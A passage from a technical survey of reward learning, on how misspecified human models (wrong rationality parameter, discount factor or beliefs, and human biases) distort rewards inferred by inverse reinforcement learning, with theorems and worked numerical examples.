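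The optimality model does worst. Theorem 3.3 shows that it cannot recover the full ranking of policies even from a flawless driver. The learner sees only which actions the driver considers acceptable in each state. With three actions at each of ten junctions, there are 7¹⁰ (about 282 million) possible patterns of acceptable actions, but infinitely many ways to rank policies. The model can recover the optimal policies if the driver takes every optimal action and no other. But the learner reads the pattern as the exact list of optimal actions, so if the driver departs from that list at all, the learner infers the wrong optimal policies.

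By Theorem 3.4, the maximum causal entropy model recovers the full ranking only if its sole error is in the entropy weight α, for much the same reason as with β. Skalse and Abate found no intuitive description of the errors that leave the optimal policies intact. The two conditions for the Boltzmann-rational model are not enough, as the earlier example of three routes shows. Suppose the driver values each of the two routes that share a first stretch at 0.2 more than the lone route. A Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 1 takes the lone route 45% of the time and each of the others 27%. The driver's most common action at each junction is still the best one. But under maximum causal entropy, equally good routes are equally popular, so a learner that assumes this model infers that the lone route is worth about 0.49 more than either of the others.

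### The same problem in econometrics

Economists have long faced a version of this problem when estimating people's tastes from their choices. Their models give each option a score, a weighted sum of features such as price and travel time, and add random noise. With two options and logistic noise, this is the Boltzmann-rational model, and fitting it is ordinary logistic regression. *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Ruud, 1983) gave conditions under which the estimated weights can still be proportional to the true ones when the real noise has a different distribution. Proportional weights are usually all an economist needs, since the ratio of the time weight to the price weight shows how much money a saved minute is worth.

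The proof had a gap, which Chang, Park and Yan (2025), in *Slope Consistency of Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Binary Choice Models*, closed for choices between two options. Ruud had not shown that a positive constant of proportionality exists. A constant of zero would make every feature look irrelevant, and a negative one would turn every like into a dislike. Chang and colleagues prove that the constant is positive if, along with some technical conditions, the person picks the better option at least half the time and two further assumptions hold. One is that the noise depends on the features X only through the total score V. The other is

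E(X | V) = aV + b

which means that among choices with the same score, the average of each feature is a straight-line function of that score. This holds if the features jointly follow a normal distribution.

The inattentive driver violates only the straight-line assumption, because there are just two kinds of trip. If the differences in speed and smoothness instead followed a joint bell curve across trips, logistic regression would recover the true ratio of 2 to 1 despite the coin tosses. This is consistent with Theorem 3.2 because Skalse and Abate consider a different learner, one that reproduces the person's behaviour exactly in every state and so absorbs every distortion into the reward. The econometric learner has only one weight per feature, so it cannot match the driver on every trip, but when the features follow a bell curve, its errors do not change the ratio of the weights.

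Chang and colleagues call the straight-line assumption restrictive. One way around it, which they trace to Ruud's 1986 paper *Consistent estimation of limited dependent variable models despite misspecification of distribution*, is to reweight the observations so that their features look normally distributed. A developer who chooses which pairs of options to show people could aim for that distribution from the start. This is harder with demonstrations, because the person's own route determines which choices come up.

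### Is a wrong β harmless in practice?

According to Theorem 3.2, a mistake about β alone does not change the ranking of policies. Yet in 2022 Ghosal and colleagues reported that overestimating β can have "dire effects" on reward learning. Their simulated people moved around a 10-by-10 grid with tiles of four colours, and the reward was a number for each colour. The learner received five demonstrations, five comparisons or five emergency stops. One version of the learner assumed β = 1, another was given the true β, and a third estimated β from 20 earlier responses to known rewards.

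When people were much noisier than β = 1 implies, the version that assumed β = 1 did clearly worse than the others. When people were more reliable than that, it lost little. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise underestimating β rather than overestimating it. Fitting β also helped with some systematic biases. In one test, the simulated people were both short-sighted and fixated on the most intense moments. Regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases, on a scale where 0 matches the true reward and 1 is no better than random behaviour. Fitting β made no difference for over-optimistic people.

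A user study also tested this with seven real people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The demonstrations were deliberately difficult, with the marker moving six times a second and continuing to slide if the person pressed nothing. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations (p = 0.02). It helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The 35 trials analysed came from only seven people, so the p-values may overstate the evidence.

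The theorem assumes unlimited data, but having only five responses isn't enough on its own to explain why these results differ from it. A maximum-likelihood learner that can scale the reward freely will get the same ranking from five demonstrations whichever β it assumes. A wrong β can do damage only if something prevents the learner from rescaling the reward.

The simulations fixed the size of the reward in advance by requiring the squares of the four colour values to add up to 1. A learner that overestimates β then cannot shrink the reward to account for people's mistakes, so it has to change the relative values of the colours instead. More data may not correct this. Suppose the two-road driver, without the coin tosses, has a true β of 0.2, while the learner assumes it is 1 and knows the overall size of the reward. Even with unlimited data, the best-fitting reward values speed at 1.74 and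 smoothness at 1.40, a ratio of 1.24 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. The user study's bonus of 250 for reaching the goal could have had a similar effect, since a known bonus also fixes the scale.

Underestimating β distorts a reward of fixed size too. A perfect driver takes the quicker road on every trip. If the learner assumes β = 1, the best-fitting reward puts all the weight on speed and none on smoothness. The learner still picks the right road on both kinds of trip with this wrong reward. In the simulations, too, underestimating β hardly affected regret but increased the error in the reward values. The driver is a counterexample to a proposition by Ghosal and colleagues that the true reward is always a maximum-likelihood estimate when the person is optimal. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula.

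A prior also limits the size of the reward, though less strictly. If the prior for each reward value is a bell curve around zero, multiplying the assumed β by ten has the same effect on the inferred ranking as keeping β and making the prior ten times as wide. A wide prior makes it easy for the learner to fit the noise in a few demonstrations, while a narrow one mostly makes the inferred rewards smaller, which harms the ranking less. This would explain why overestimating β is worse when data is scarce. The prior's effect fades as demonstrations accumulate, but fixing the reward's size can distort the reward permanently. Ghosal and colleagues always used five responses and rewards of fixed size in their simulations, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

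Pooling people or types of feedback can leave the learner with the wrong reward even if it has unlimited data and can rescale the reward freely. The inattentive driver's record could equally come from a fleet in which four out of five drivers have β = 1 and the rest choose at random. A learner that assumes one β for the whole fleet will infer the same wrong ratio of 2.5 to 1. The error is greater if the noisy and the reliable evidence concern different features. Suppose smoothness is worth 2 and speed is worth 1. The learner gets its evidence about smoothness from a person's clumsy demonstrations, with β = 0.5, and its evidence about speed from their careful comparisons, with β = 5. If it assumes β = 1 for both, it will infer 1 for smoothness and 5 for speed. It will think speed matters five times as much as smoothness, when it matters half as much.

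Pooling cannot explain the results of the simulations with a single type of feedback, because each simulated person had only one β. It may have contributed to the results when Ghosal and colleagues mixed demonstrations at β = 0.1 with stops at β = 1 and comparisons at β = 10. In that test, a wrong β did further harm by leading the learner to select the wrong kind of feedback.

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test with *MAVRL*, a system that learns one reward from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together. Their grid tests used one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops, all simulated. They then made the feedback far noisier than the learner assumed. Demonstrations had a β of 0.1 instead of the assumed 10, and comparisons had 0.01 instead of 5. They also added noise to the ratings and made the simulated supervisor slower to stop the agent than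 the learner assumed. The table gives average scores over ten runs on a grid with a cliff, where 100 is near-optimal and 0 is random behaviour.

| Feedback the learner misjudged | That type alone, before | That type alone, after | All four types together, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59 | 47 | 90 |
| Demonstrations | 80 | 15 | 38 |
| Ratings | 41 | 30 | 100 |
| Stops | 84 | 29 | 100 |
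| All four | – | – | 43 |

When none of the four types of feedback was misjudged, combining them gave a score of 100. The other types made up for bad comparisons, ratings or stops, but not for a bad demonstration. Results were similar on a second grid, where the score was 50 with a bad demonstration and at least 90 when any one of the other types was bad. A likely reason is that the learner treated a nearly random walk as the work of a near-perfect expert, so it counted every step as strong evidence. It couldn't compensate by shrinking the whole reward, because the other feedback also depended on the reward's size.

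But these drops combine two effects, because the feedback became less informative at the same time as the learner's assumption became wrong. Even a learner with the correct β would learn little from one demonstration at β = 0.1. It could have mostly ignored that demonstration and relied on the other three types of feedback, but Baur and colleagues did not test such a learner. The older simulations by Ghosal and colleagues did include a learner that knew the true β, so they are better evidence that the wrong assumption itself does harm.

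## Does a small error in the human model mean a small error in the reward?

No real person will meet the exact conditions under which a wrong human model does no harm, so a developer can at best hope for a model that is nearly right. If a nearly right model gives a nearly right reward, every improvement in modelling people helps. Otherwise, a learner may become certain of a badly wrong reward even though its model predicts people well.

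Hong and colleagues argue that small errors in the human model usually mean small errors in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, argue that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. Both groups support their claims with theorems, and the theorems are compatible.

### A tiny bias that ruins the inference

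Hong and colleagues begin with a result that counts against their own position. They measure the error in the human model by the KL divergence between the person's choices and the model's predictions, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters. These parameters are the numbers that define the reward function, such as the value of the far café.

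Their Theorem 2 shows that a small error in the human model can produce a large error in the reward when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. For any human model, any set of demonstrations and any small number ε, there is a possible person whose behaviour diverges from the model by less than ε in every state and under every reward, but whose reward the learner infers with a squared error of more than half the largest possible. This is true even though each recorded action is the one this person was most likely to take.

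In their illustration, a person picks a number a between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of

a^θ · (1 − a)^(1 − θ)

A person choosing numbers prefers low ones if θ is near 0 and high ones if θ is near 1. The learner assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, which is correct except when θ is below 0.001. The person is then a billion times more likely to choose from one tiny interval than the model predicts. Suppose this interval lies near 1 and the learner sees a single choice from it. The learner concludes that θ is near 1, when it is actually near 0.

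A billionfold bias counts as small here because the sliver can be as narrow as we like. If it is a trillionth wide, the KL divergence is only about 0.01 nats. But the person then picks from the sliver only about six times in 10,000, so its numbers are "most likely" only in the sense that the probability density is highest there. Both demonstrations in a pair would come from the sliver about once in three million pairs, and a long record from this person would be almost entirely ordinary choices that point to the right θ.

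Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial because it fixes the demonstrations first and then invents a person who is biased at exactly those actions. It shows that a small KL divergence can't guarantee a good inference from every possible dataset, but it gives little evidence about what happens as real demonstrations accumulate.

### A bound for ordinary errors

Their main result, Theorem 3, is more hopeful:

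average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

The KL divergence compares the person's behaviour with the model's predictions only at the true reward, and is averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which requires the log-probability of every action in every state to curve downwards at a rate of at least c as the reward parameters change.

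With unlimited data, the bound follows from the arithmetic of the two cafés. Let θ be the true reward and θ′ the best-fitting one. The advantage of θ′ is the difference between their divergences, and it can't exceed the divergence of θ, because no divergence is negative. If the fit gets worse at a rate of at least c as we move away from θ′, then

(c/2) · |θ − θ′|² ≤ KL(real ‖ θ) − KL(real ‖ θ′) ≤ KL(real ‖ θ)

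So if the model predicts fairly well how someone with the true reward behaves, no other reward can make its predictions much more accurate, and any reward that makes them slightly more accurate must be close to the true one.

The café example is consistent with this. The assistant assumes a discount factor of 0.95, and the true value of the far café is 2.

| Person's discount factor | KL divergence at the true value (nats) | Best-fitting value of the far café |
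|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.94 | 0.0006 | 1.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 1.76 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.37 |
| 0.60 | 2.08 | 0.91 |

The bound is loose. In the last row the actual error is 1.09, but the bound allows 3.3 because the curvature drops as low as 0.38 between 0.91 and 2. If the assistant also considers values up to 4, the bound allows an error of over 200. The curvature is almost zero near 4 because someone who valued the far café at 4 would practically never stop at the near one, and neither would someone who valued it at 3.9. The bound is useful only if the learner can restrict the rewards it considers to a fairly narrow range.

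The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the bound. Hong and colleagues assume that the true reward is the unique best fit to the recorded data under the correct human model. This assumption excludes ordinary sampling noise, so the bound covers only the error due to the wrong model.

They also bound the KL divergence for two particular biases. Suppose first that the person has false beliefs about how the world works. Let Δ be the largest gap between the believed and actual probabilities of what an action leads to (the sum of the absolute differences). With |A| actions and rewards no larger than R in size,

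KL ≤ 2·|A|·R·Δ / (1 − γ)²

If the person instead discounts at γ\* while the learner assumes γ,

KL ≤ 2·|A|·R·|γ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ\*))

Both bounds grow in proportion to the bias, but the constants are very large. With four actions, a maximum reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, the second formula gives a bound of 80 nats. This bound is uninformative, because rewards between −1 and 1 limit how strongly the learner's model can rule out any action, which already keeps the divergence below about 41 nats for any person. For the formula to guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1 nats, the learner's discount factor would have to be within about 0.00003 of the person's. In the café, an error of 0.05 produced a divergence of only 0.02 nats.

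### When does strong log-concavity hold?

The condition, as Hong and colleagues explain it, is roughly that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it must not become more attractive again as the parameter rises further. Ordinary navigation can break this condition. In their three-by-three grid, going up from the centre is the best move when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

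A more basic problem is that the condition requires positive curvature in every state, but the curvature is zero wherever all actions have the same result. A driver stuck in a traffic jam, for example, gets the same result whatever they do, so their behaviour there doesn't depend on their reward and the log-probabilities are flat. One such state is enough to violate the condition. The gridworlds in Hong and colleagues' own experiments contain such states, because an agent that enters certain squares is stuck there for the rest of the run.

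The condition also limits how many parameters the reward can have. Choice probabilities over five actions contain only four free numbers, since they must add up to 1, so we can learn at most four independent facts about the reward from one state. With five or more parameters, there is always a direction in which changing them leaves all five probabilities the same to a first approximation, and the average curvature in that direction is zero.

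The derivation above needs a much weaker condition than the one stated. It uses only the curvature of the learner's model, averaged over the states the person visits. It therefore still holds if a traffic jam contributes no curvature, and different junctions can provide information about different parameters.

Averaging can't help when a change in the reward leaves behaviour the same everywhere. Villin and colleagues identify two such changes, potential shaping and changes to rewards in states that the person cannot reach. No number of demonstrations in the same environment will reveal them. If the reward has a separate number for each state and action, such changes always exist, so c is zero and Theorem 3 gives no guarantee.

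This matters in practice even when the human model is correct. In one of their simulations, learners inferred 100 reward numbers from 100 demonstrations and then had to act in 1,000 new environments. The worst-case loss was 0.18 for learners that had watched the expert in one environment and 0.03 for learners that had chosen among ten.

### Gridworlds, a lunar lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues tested their optimistic prediction in experiments from 2022. Simulated people crossed 8-by-4 grids towards a goal worth 3, avoiding lava and passing a square that gave a reward of 1 to anyone who stopped there. The learner had to infer only the goal's value. Moves failed to go as intended 30% of the time. Some of the simulated people underestimated this risk, while others discounted the future too heavily. In all three grids, when their behaviour differed only slightly from the human model,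 the error in the inferred reward was also small.

The divergence also predicted the reward error better than the size of the false belief did. In one grid, the reward error rose unusually fast as the belief got worse, and so did the divergence.

They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a craft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position, choosing among 32 possibilities after 10,000 observations. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines pushed sideways, and others had not finished training.

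Ten real people also played a simplified version. They tended to misjudge gravity and to crash before reaching pads off to one side. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the pooled flights and treated that policy as the true human behaviour. They then gave the learner a series of human models, each a mixture of this policy and a near-optimal pilot. The reward error shrank as the human policy's share of the mixture grew.

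This last result is weaker than it sounds, because the mixtures follow a single path towards a model that is exactly right by construction. A human model built from psychological research could be equally close in KL divergence but wrong in a different way. All these experiments also had just one unknown reward parameter, so they could not show what happens when many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. The 2026 experiments by Villin and colleagues have many more parameters, but their simulated experts follow the assumed human model exactly.

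### The STARC distance

Skalse and Abate object to measuring reward errors by the distance between parameters. Doubling every reward changes the parameters a lot but leaves the ranking of policies the same. Reversing the sign of every reward also reverses the ranking, yet it barely changes the parameters if the rewards are all tiny.

They use the STARC distance instead, which they compute in three steps:

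1. Apply potential shaping, and move reward between the possible outcomes of each action without changing its average, until the reward function is as small as possible (measured by the sum of squares). This removes everything that has no effect on the ranking except scale.
2. Divide the result by its length, which removes scale.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

In symbols, where s(R) is the reward after the first two steps,

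d(R₁, R₂) = ½ · ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

The STARC distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. In the earlier example, the driver values three routes at 10, 6 and 0, while the learner estimates 10, 2 and 0. For a single choice like this, the first step is to subtract the average, and the STARC distance is 0.22. A small distance guarantees that acting on the wrong reward loses little compared with the gap between the best and worst policies. A large distance means that some choice between policies would lose a lot relative to that gap.

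With this distance, Skalse and Abate extend their earlier exact conditions to approximate ones. The Boltzmann-rational model gives a reward within distance ε of the true reward exactly when the person behaves as the model predicts for some reward within ε of their own. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), corrects a factor of two in the accompanying formula. For ε = 0.1, the reward may change by about 20% of the length it has after the first step.

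They also show that the learned reward can be far from the true one even if the person's behaviour is always close to what the model predicts. This holds for every continuous human model, meaning one in which a small change in reward produces a small change in behaviour. The Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models are both continuous. However small the deviation in behaviour, the STARC distance between the learned and true rewards can be arbitrarily close to 1.

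The proof relies on people who are almost indifferent between their options. A driver who prefers the motorway by 0.004 units takes it 50.1% of the time if β is 1. If a slight bias lowers this to 49.9%, the learner infers the opposite preference, which puts the STARC distance at its maximum of 1 even though the mistake makes almost no difference to the driver. Skalse and Abate acknowledge in the longer paper that the proof shows a problem only for rewards close to zero.

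Requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't solve the problem, because a reward can contain large numbers that cancel out and still leave the person almost indifferent. Such cancellation also makes errors in the discount factor dangerous.

### A loan at the person's own rate of interest

Anna and Ben each pass a shop on the way home. Anna can stop for an ice cream, which gives her 1 unit of reward and has no further consequences. Ben can stop to borrow money, which gives him 189 units of reward at once and takes away 200 one step later. Walking past gives each of them 0.

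Both of them act with a discount factor of 0.94, so stopping is worth 1 to Anna and

189 − 0.94 × 200 = 1

to Ben. If β is 1, each of them stops 73% of the time, and a learner that sees only whether they stop can't tell them apart. Ben's reward is Anna's reward plus potential shaping at a discount factor of 0.94, with Φ equal to 200 at the shop and 0 elsewhere. Potential shaping works like a loan at the person's own rate of interest: it moves reward between one step and the next on terms that leave the person no better or worse off.

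Now suppose that on reflection both would endorse a discount factor of 0.95, and that the learner assumes they act on it. The learner infers that stopping is worth 1 to each of them. It is right about Anna. But by Ben's own considered standard, stopping is worth

189 − 0.95 × 200 = −1

The learner ranks Ben's two options the wrong way round, so its STARC distance from his true reward is 1.

A smaller error in the discount factor doesn't remove the danger. If Ben acts with a discount factor of 0.949, a loan of 1,899 now for 2,000 later has the same effect. Theorem 4 of the conference paper shows more generally that if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, a STARC distance below 0.5 can't be guaranteed. The theorem applies to any human model whose predictions potential shaping doesn't change, which includes all three standard models, and to any environment in which actions make a difference.

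The figure of 0.5 comes from the distance between Anna's and Ben's rewards, which are 1 apart by the standard considered here but lead to the same behaviour. Any single reward that the learner infers from this behaviour must be at least 0.5 away from one of them. Skalse and Abate describe rewards at this distance as nearly orthogonal, although by their formula 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and rewards at right angles are about 0.71 apart. A reward that treats all policies as equally good is also exactly 0.5 away from any reward that doesn't. The best guarantee still possible is therefore no better than the one a learner would get by ignoring the data and concluding that the person doesn't care about anything.

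If 0.94 is the right discount factor and the learner wrongly assumes 0.95, the danger is that it may invent large rewards that nearly cancel. It could explain Anna's ice cream as a reward of −189 followed by one of 200, which together are worth 1 at 0.95 but −1 at 0.94. A learner that prefers small rewards would avoid this explanation. But that preference doesn't help when the person's impatience is a mistake, because then the large cancelling rewards are real.

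Theorem 5 gives the same result for errors about how the world works. In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent moves around a slippery grid where the action "right" takes it straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for any of these moves. Another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Both give 1 on average, so they lead to the same behaviour. On a grid that isn't slippery, "right" always leads straight right, so the first gives 1 for the action and the second gives −1. Such pairs exist even when the error in the probabilities is tiny, provided the rewards for individual outcomes are large enough.

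The longer paper proves that errors of either kind can also make the learner get the optimal policies wrong, not just the ranking of inferior ones. It leaves open whether similar results hold for hyperbolic discounting, in which a person is especially impatient about short delays. Many behavioural scientists think this describes people better than a constant discount factor does.

### Why the two answers differ

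A small error in a parameter of the human model can be a large error in its predictions. By Skalse and Abate's measure, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor is small. Hong and colleagues would instead measure how far Ben's behaviour departs from what the learner's model predicts for his true reward. The model predicts that he will stop 27% of the time, but he stops 73% of the time, which gives a KL divergence of 0.46 nats. This is more than for the café person with a discount factor of 0.8, and it is still 0.46 with the larger loan and a discount error of 0.001. Ben is not a counterexample to Theorem 3, because the bound for myopia includes the maximum reward R, so a large loan makes the bound large too.

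The two sides also disagree about what counts as a large error in the reward. Suppose the learner has already learned from other observations that the loan brings Ben 189. To explain how often he stops, it sets the cost of repayment at 197.9 instead of 200. Every reward is then within about 1% of its true value, but the learner still gives Ben the wrong advice about whether to stop. He loses 1 unit by following it, which is small next to sums of around 200 but is the most he can lose in this choice. The STARC distance measures the loss relative to how much can be lost in the environment, so it counts this as a complete failure.

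The bound from Hong and colleagues applies to one true reward, and its tightness depends on how well the model fits people with that reward. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every reward the learner might face, so a single reward for which it fails is enough to rule it out, even if it holds for all the others. As a compromise, they suggest finding a set of rewards that very probably contains the true one, such as all the simple ones, and proving a guarantee for that set. It is hard to choose a set that leaves out the rewards for which the guarantee fails but still includes the person's real one.

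In the loan example, with a discount error of 0.01 and 1 unit at stake, the learner misjudges a loan only if the repayment is over 100 units. A developer who knew that such a restriction ruled out amounts this large relative to the stakes could trust the inferred ranking for that choice. Assuming there are no such amounts seems safe enough for routes across a city, but much less safe for a degree, a mortgage or a course of medical treatment, where large costs and benefits fall years apart and nearly balance.

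Finally, Hong and colleagues assume that one reward fits the data best, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases. A learner with only one unknown parameter, as in the grids and Lunar Lander, can't exchange Anna's reward for Ben's, but a learner with a separate reward for every state and action easily can. The optimistic experiments therefore support using reward functions with few parameters, but they provide little evidence about flexible ones. Skalse and Abate prove theorems about unlimited data and don't measure how often the bad cases occur.

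### A slightly mistaken expert

In a November 2026 analysis, Villin and colleagues measure error in a third way, by how much the learner loses when it acts on the inferred reward in a range of environments. A slightly mistaken expert adds a loss that more data cannot remove. For small errors, this loss grows roughly with the square of the error in the expert's reward, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter.

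The same holds if the expert's choices are more or less random than the learner assumes. Villin and colleagues show that the added loss is at most proportional to the square of the relative mismatch, so their bound for a 10% mismatch is a quarter of their bound for a 20% mismatch. A wrong β rescales the reward without changing how it ranks policies, but the scale matters here because the loss includes a bonus for unpredictable behaviour.

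This supports the optimistic side only if the one reward that explains the expert's behaviour everywhere lies very close to the true reward. The permitted distance is 1/(η·B·H·(H + 1)), where η plays the role of β, B limits the size of the reward features and H is the number of steps in a demonstration. In the paper's experiments, η was 20, B was 1 and demonstrations lasted 100 steps, so the permitted distance would be about 0.000005, for reward parameters with a total length of up to 1. The true tolerance may well be far greater, since such proofs are usually conservative. But a person whose discount factor differs from the assumed one by 0.01 could easily fall outside the proven range.

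## What do particular human biases do to the inferred reward?

Which way the inferred reward is wrong depends on the bias, and can't be determined from a bound on the size of the error. A learner that doesn't account for a person's short-sightedness will infer that they care little about distant outcomes, and one that doesn't account for their overconfidence will infer that they don't mind danger. Researchers have mostly measured the size of these errors in simulations, with very little data from real people.

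### One equation and seven distortions

The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onwards for someone who acts optimally. The Bellman equation defines it in terms of the states that may come next:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′) ], summing over next states s′

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulate people with different biases by changing one part of this equation at a time. Softening the maximum produces a Boltzmann-rational person. The table lists their other changes and the mistake each one causes when the learner assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational.

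| Bias | Change to the equation | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic discounting | A lower γ | Overrates near rewards compared with distant ones |
| Short horizon | Only h rounds of the calculation, so nothing further off counts | Underrates whatever lies beyond the horizon |
| Hyperbolic discounting | (r + V) / (1 + kV) in place of r + γV | Underrates distant rewards, especially large ones |
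| Illusion of control | P raised to a power n above 1, then rescaled | Underrates the harm of unlikely accidents |
| Optimism | P multiplied by exp(ω(r + γV)), then rescaled | Underrates the harm of bad outcomes |
| Loss aversion | log(1 + gain) or −c·log(1 + loss) in place of r | Overrates losses compared with gains if c is above 1, and underrates large amounts |
| Focus on peaks | The larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV | Overrates brief peaks compared with steady rewards |

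Some of these biases can make a learner underestimate how bad an outcome is for someone, or even infer that they like it. Suppose a driver can take a short cut that is clear 80% of the time, which is worth 1, and jammed 20% of the time, which is worth −5. The short cut is worth −0.2 on average, so the driver should stay on the main road, which is worth 0. With an illusion of control of n = 2, the driver acts as if the chance of a jam were only 6%. A learner that knows the real odds, the value of a clear road and β, but doesn't account for the bias, will infer that a jam is worth only −0.76. An optimist with ω = 0.5 puts the chance of a jam at about 1%, and the learner concludes that this driver enjoys jams. The optimist even takes the short cut more readily when a jam is worth −5 than when it is worth −1, because the formula for optimism makes worse outcomes seem less likely.

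Loss aversion changes only the reward, so a loss-averse person behaves exactly like an unbiased person with a different reward. The learner infers this distorted reward in every environment. A gain of 10 counts for 2.4 and a gain of 1 for 0.69, so the learner infers that the larger gain is worth about 3.5 times as much as the smaller one instead of ten times. Observing the person in new environments would never show whether the inferred reward is wrong, since the person may simply hate losing.

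The hyperbolic formula shrinks a reward V that is n steps away to V/(1 + kVn). With k = 0.5 and five steps to go, a reward of 10 counts for 0.38 and a reward of 2 for 0.33. A learner that assumes ordinary discounting will infer that the person values the two rewards almost equally.

People who discount future rewards exponentially normally stick to their plans, but people who discount hyperbolically often don't. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) distinguishes naive from sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. A naive person sets off for somewhere else but gives in to temptation when they pass a doughnut shop, while a sophisticated person expects to give in and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. A learner that ignores the bias wrongly infers that the naive person likes doughnuts best and that the sophisticated person dislikes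 the shop. In a simulation in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019), the sophisticated person's detour was also more dangerous, so a learner might conclude that they don't mind danger.

### Worse than keeping the prior

Chan, Critch and Dragan tested their biases in 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three states gave rewards, each with four possible values, which makes 64 candidate reward functions. The learner observed 3, 15 or 30 steps and applied Bayes' rule exactly. Its score was the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. A learner that ignores the data and gives all 64 candidates equal probability has a log loss of 4.16.

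Treating biased people as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10 raised the learner's log loss by far more than the largest difference between biases under the correct model. Sometimes the learner would have had a lower log loss if it had kept its prior. But log loss penalizes overconfidence heavily. A learner that gives the true reward a probability of one in a million scores 13.8 on that run, which can outweigh several good runs. The results therefore show that the learner became confident of wrong rewards, but they don't measure how much worse its decisions would have been.

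A small grid with two rewarding squares illustrates the error. A person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to the smaller reward because the larger one is more than four steps away. A learner that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the near reward can't be much smaller than the far one.

In many cases, a learner that knew the type of a person's bias but not its strength inferred the reward much better than one that assumed the person was Boltzmann-rational. The assumed type could even be slightly wrong. Assuming a low discount factor helped when the person actually planned a fixed number of steps ahead, and vice versa.

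All of these people were simulated. As *Human irrationality* explains, experimenters can't choose which biases a volunteer has. They also can't check an inferred reward against the volunteer's real one without first assuming how that reward produces behaviour.

### When a bias reveals more than perfect planning

In the same experiments, a learner with enough data and the correct model of the bias could infer the reward better from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. This was true for at least one strength of every bias except loss aversion. Optimism with ω = 3.16 worked best, followed by the illusion-of-control formula with n = 0.1. At that value, the formula describes the opposite of the illusion, because the person treats every possible outcome of an action as almost equally likely.

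Mutual information measures how much behaviour reveals about a reward:

I(reward; behaviour) = H(reward) − H(reward | behaviour)

H(reward) is the learner's uncertainty about the reward before watching, and H(reward | behaviour) is its average uncertainty afterwards. If a person would behave the same way under every candidate reward, the learner gains no information about the reward by watching them, however well they plan.

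A driving simulation shows how short-sightedness can help a learner infer the reward. A driver wants to merge into the right-hand lane, where two cars are travelling more slowly than the driver would like. The learner knows everything about the driver's reward except the weight on speed, which has four possible values. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever the weight is. A driver who plans three or five steps ahead also merges there if the weight is low, but tries to overtake the front car by going off the road if the weight is high enough. The learner starts with log 4, or 1.39 nats, of uncertainty. Watching the driver who plans seven steps ahead removes 0.004 nats of it, while watching the one who plans three steps ahead removes 0.70, about as much as the answer to one yes-or-no question.

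The learner in this test knew the driver's horizon. If it had assumed a horizon of seven, it could have explained driving off the road only by inferring that the driver cared more about speed, or less about staying on the road, than they really did. Chan, Critch and Dragan acknowledge that a learner needs a precise model of a bias to benefit from it.

They also prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour can reveal everything about a reward when perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing. A perfectly rational driver always takes the better road, whether it is better by 1 unit or by 10, but a Boltzmann-rational driver takes the worse road less often as the gap grows. The proof assumes that the learner knows the exact choice probabilities. In practice, the learner would need to observe an enormous number of trips to tell large gaps apart. With β = 1, the driver takes the worse road about once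 in 22,000 trips if the gap is 10 and once in 60,000 if it is 11.

### People who are still learning

People often make choices before they know what they like. Suppose someone new to a city splits their first 50 visits equally between two cafés, then picks the better one 90% of the time. A machine that treats every visit as an informed choice, with β = 1, will typically estimate the difference in value at 0.85 after 100 visits and 1.99 after 1,000, when the correct figure is 2.20. Exploration makes the person look more indifferent than they are, but the error shrinks as the early visits become a smaller part of the record.

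Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove a general version of this. They assume that the person makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on their current estimates of the rewards, and that the average error in those estimates shrinks towards zero. The machine counts how often the person picks each option and calculates

estimated reward of a = (1/β) · [ log(frequency of a) − average log frequency of all options ]

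A machine would do this if it assumed the person had known their own tastes from the start. If the person's total error after T choices grows like √T, the machine's average error shrinks roughly like √(log T / T). This guarantee requires a known β and is weak for options the person rarely picks. A similar result holds when there are many states, with less weight on states the person rarely visits.

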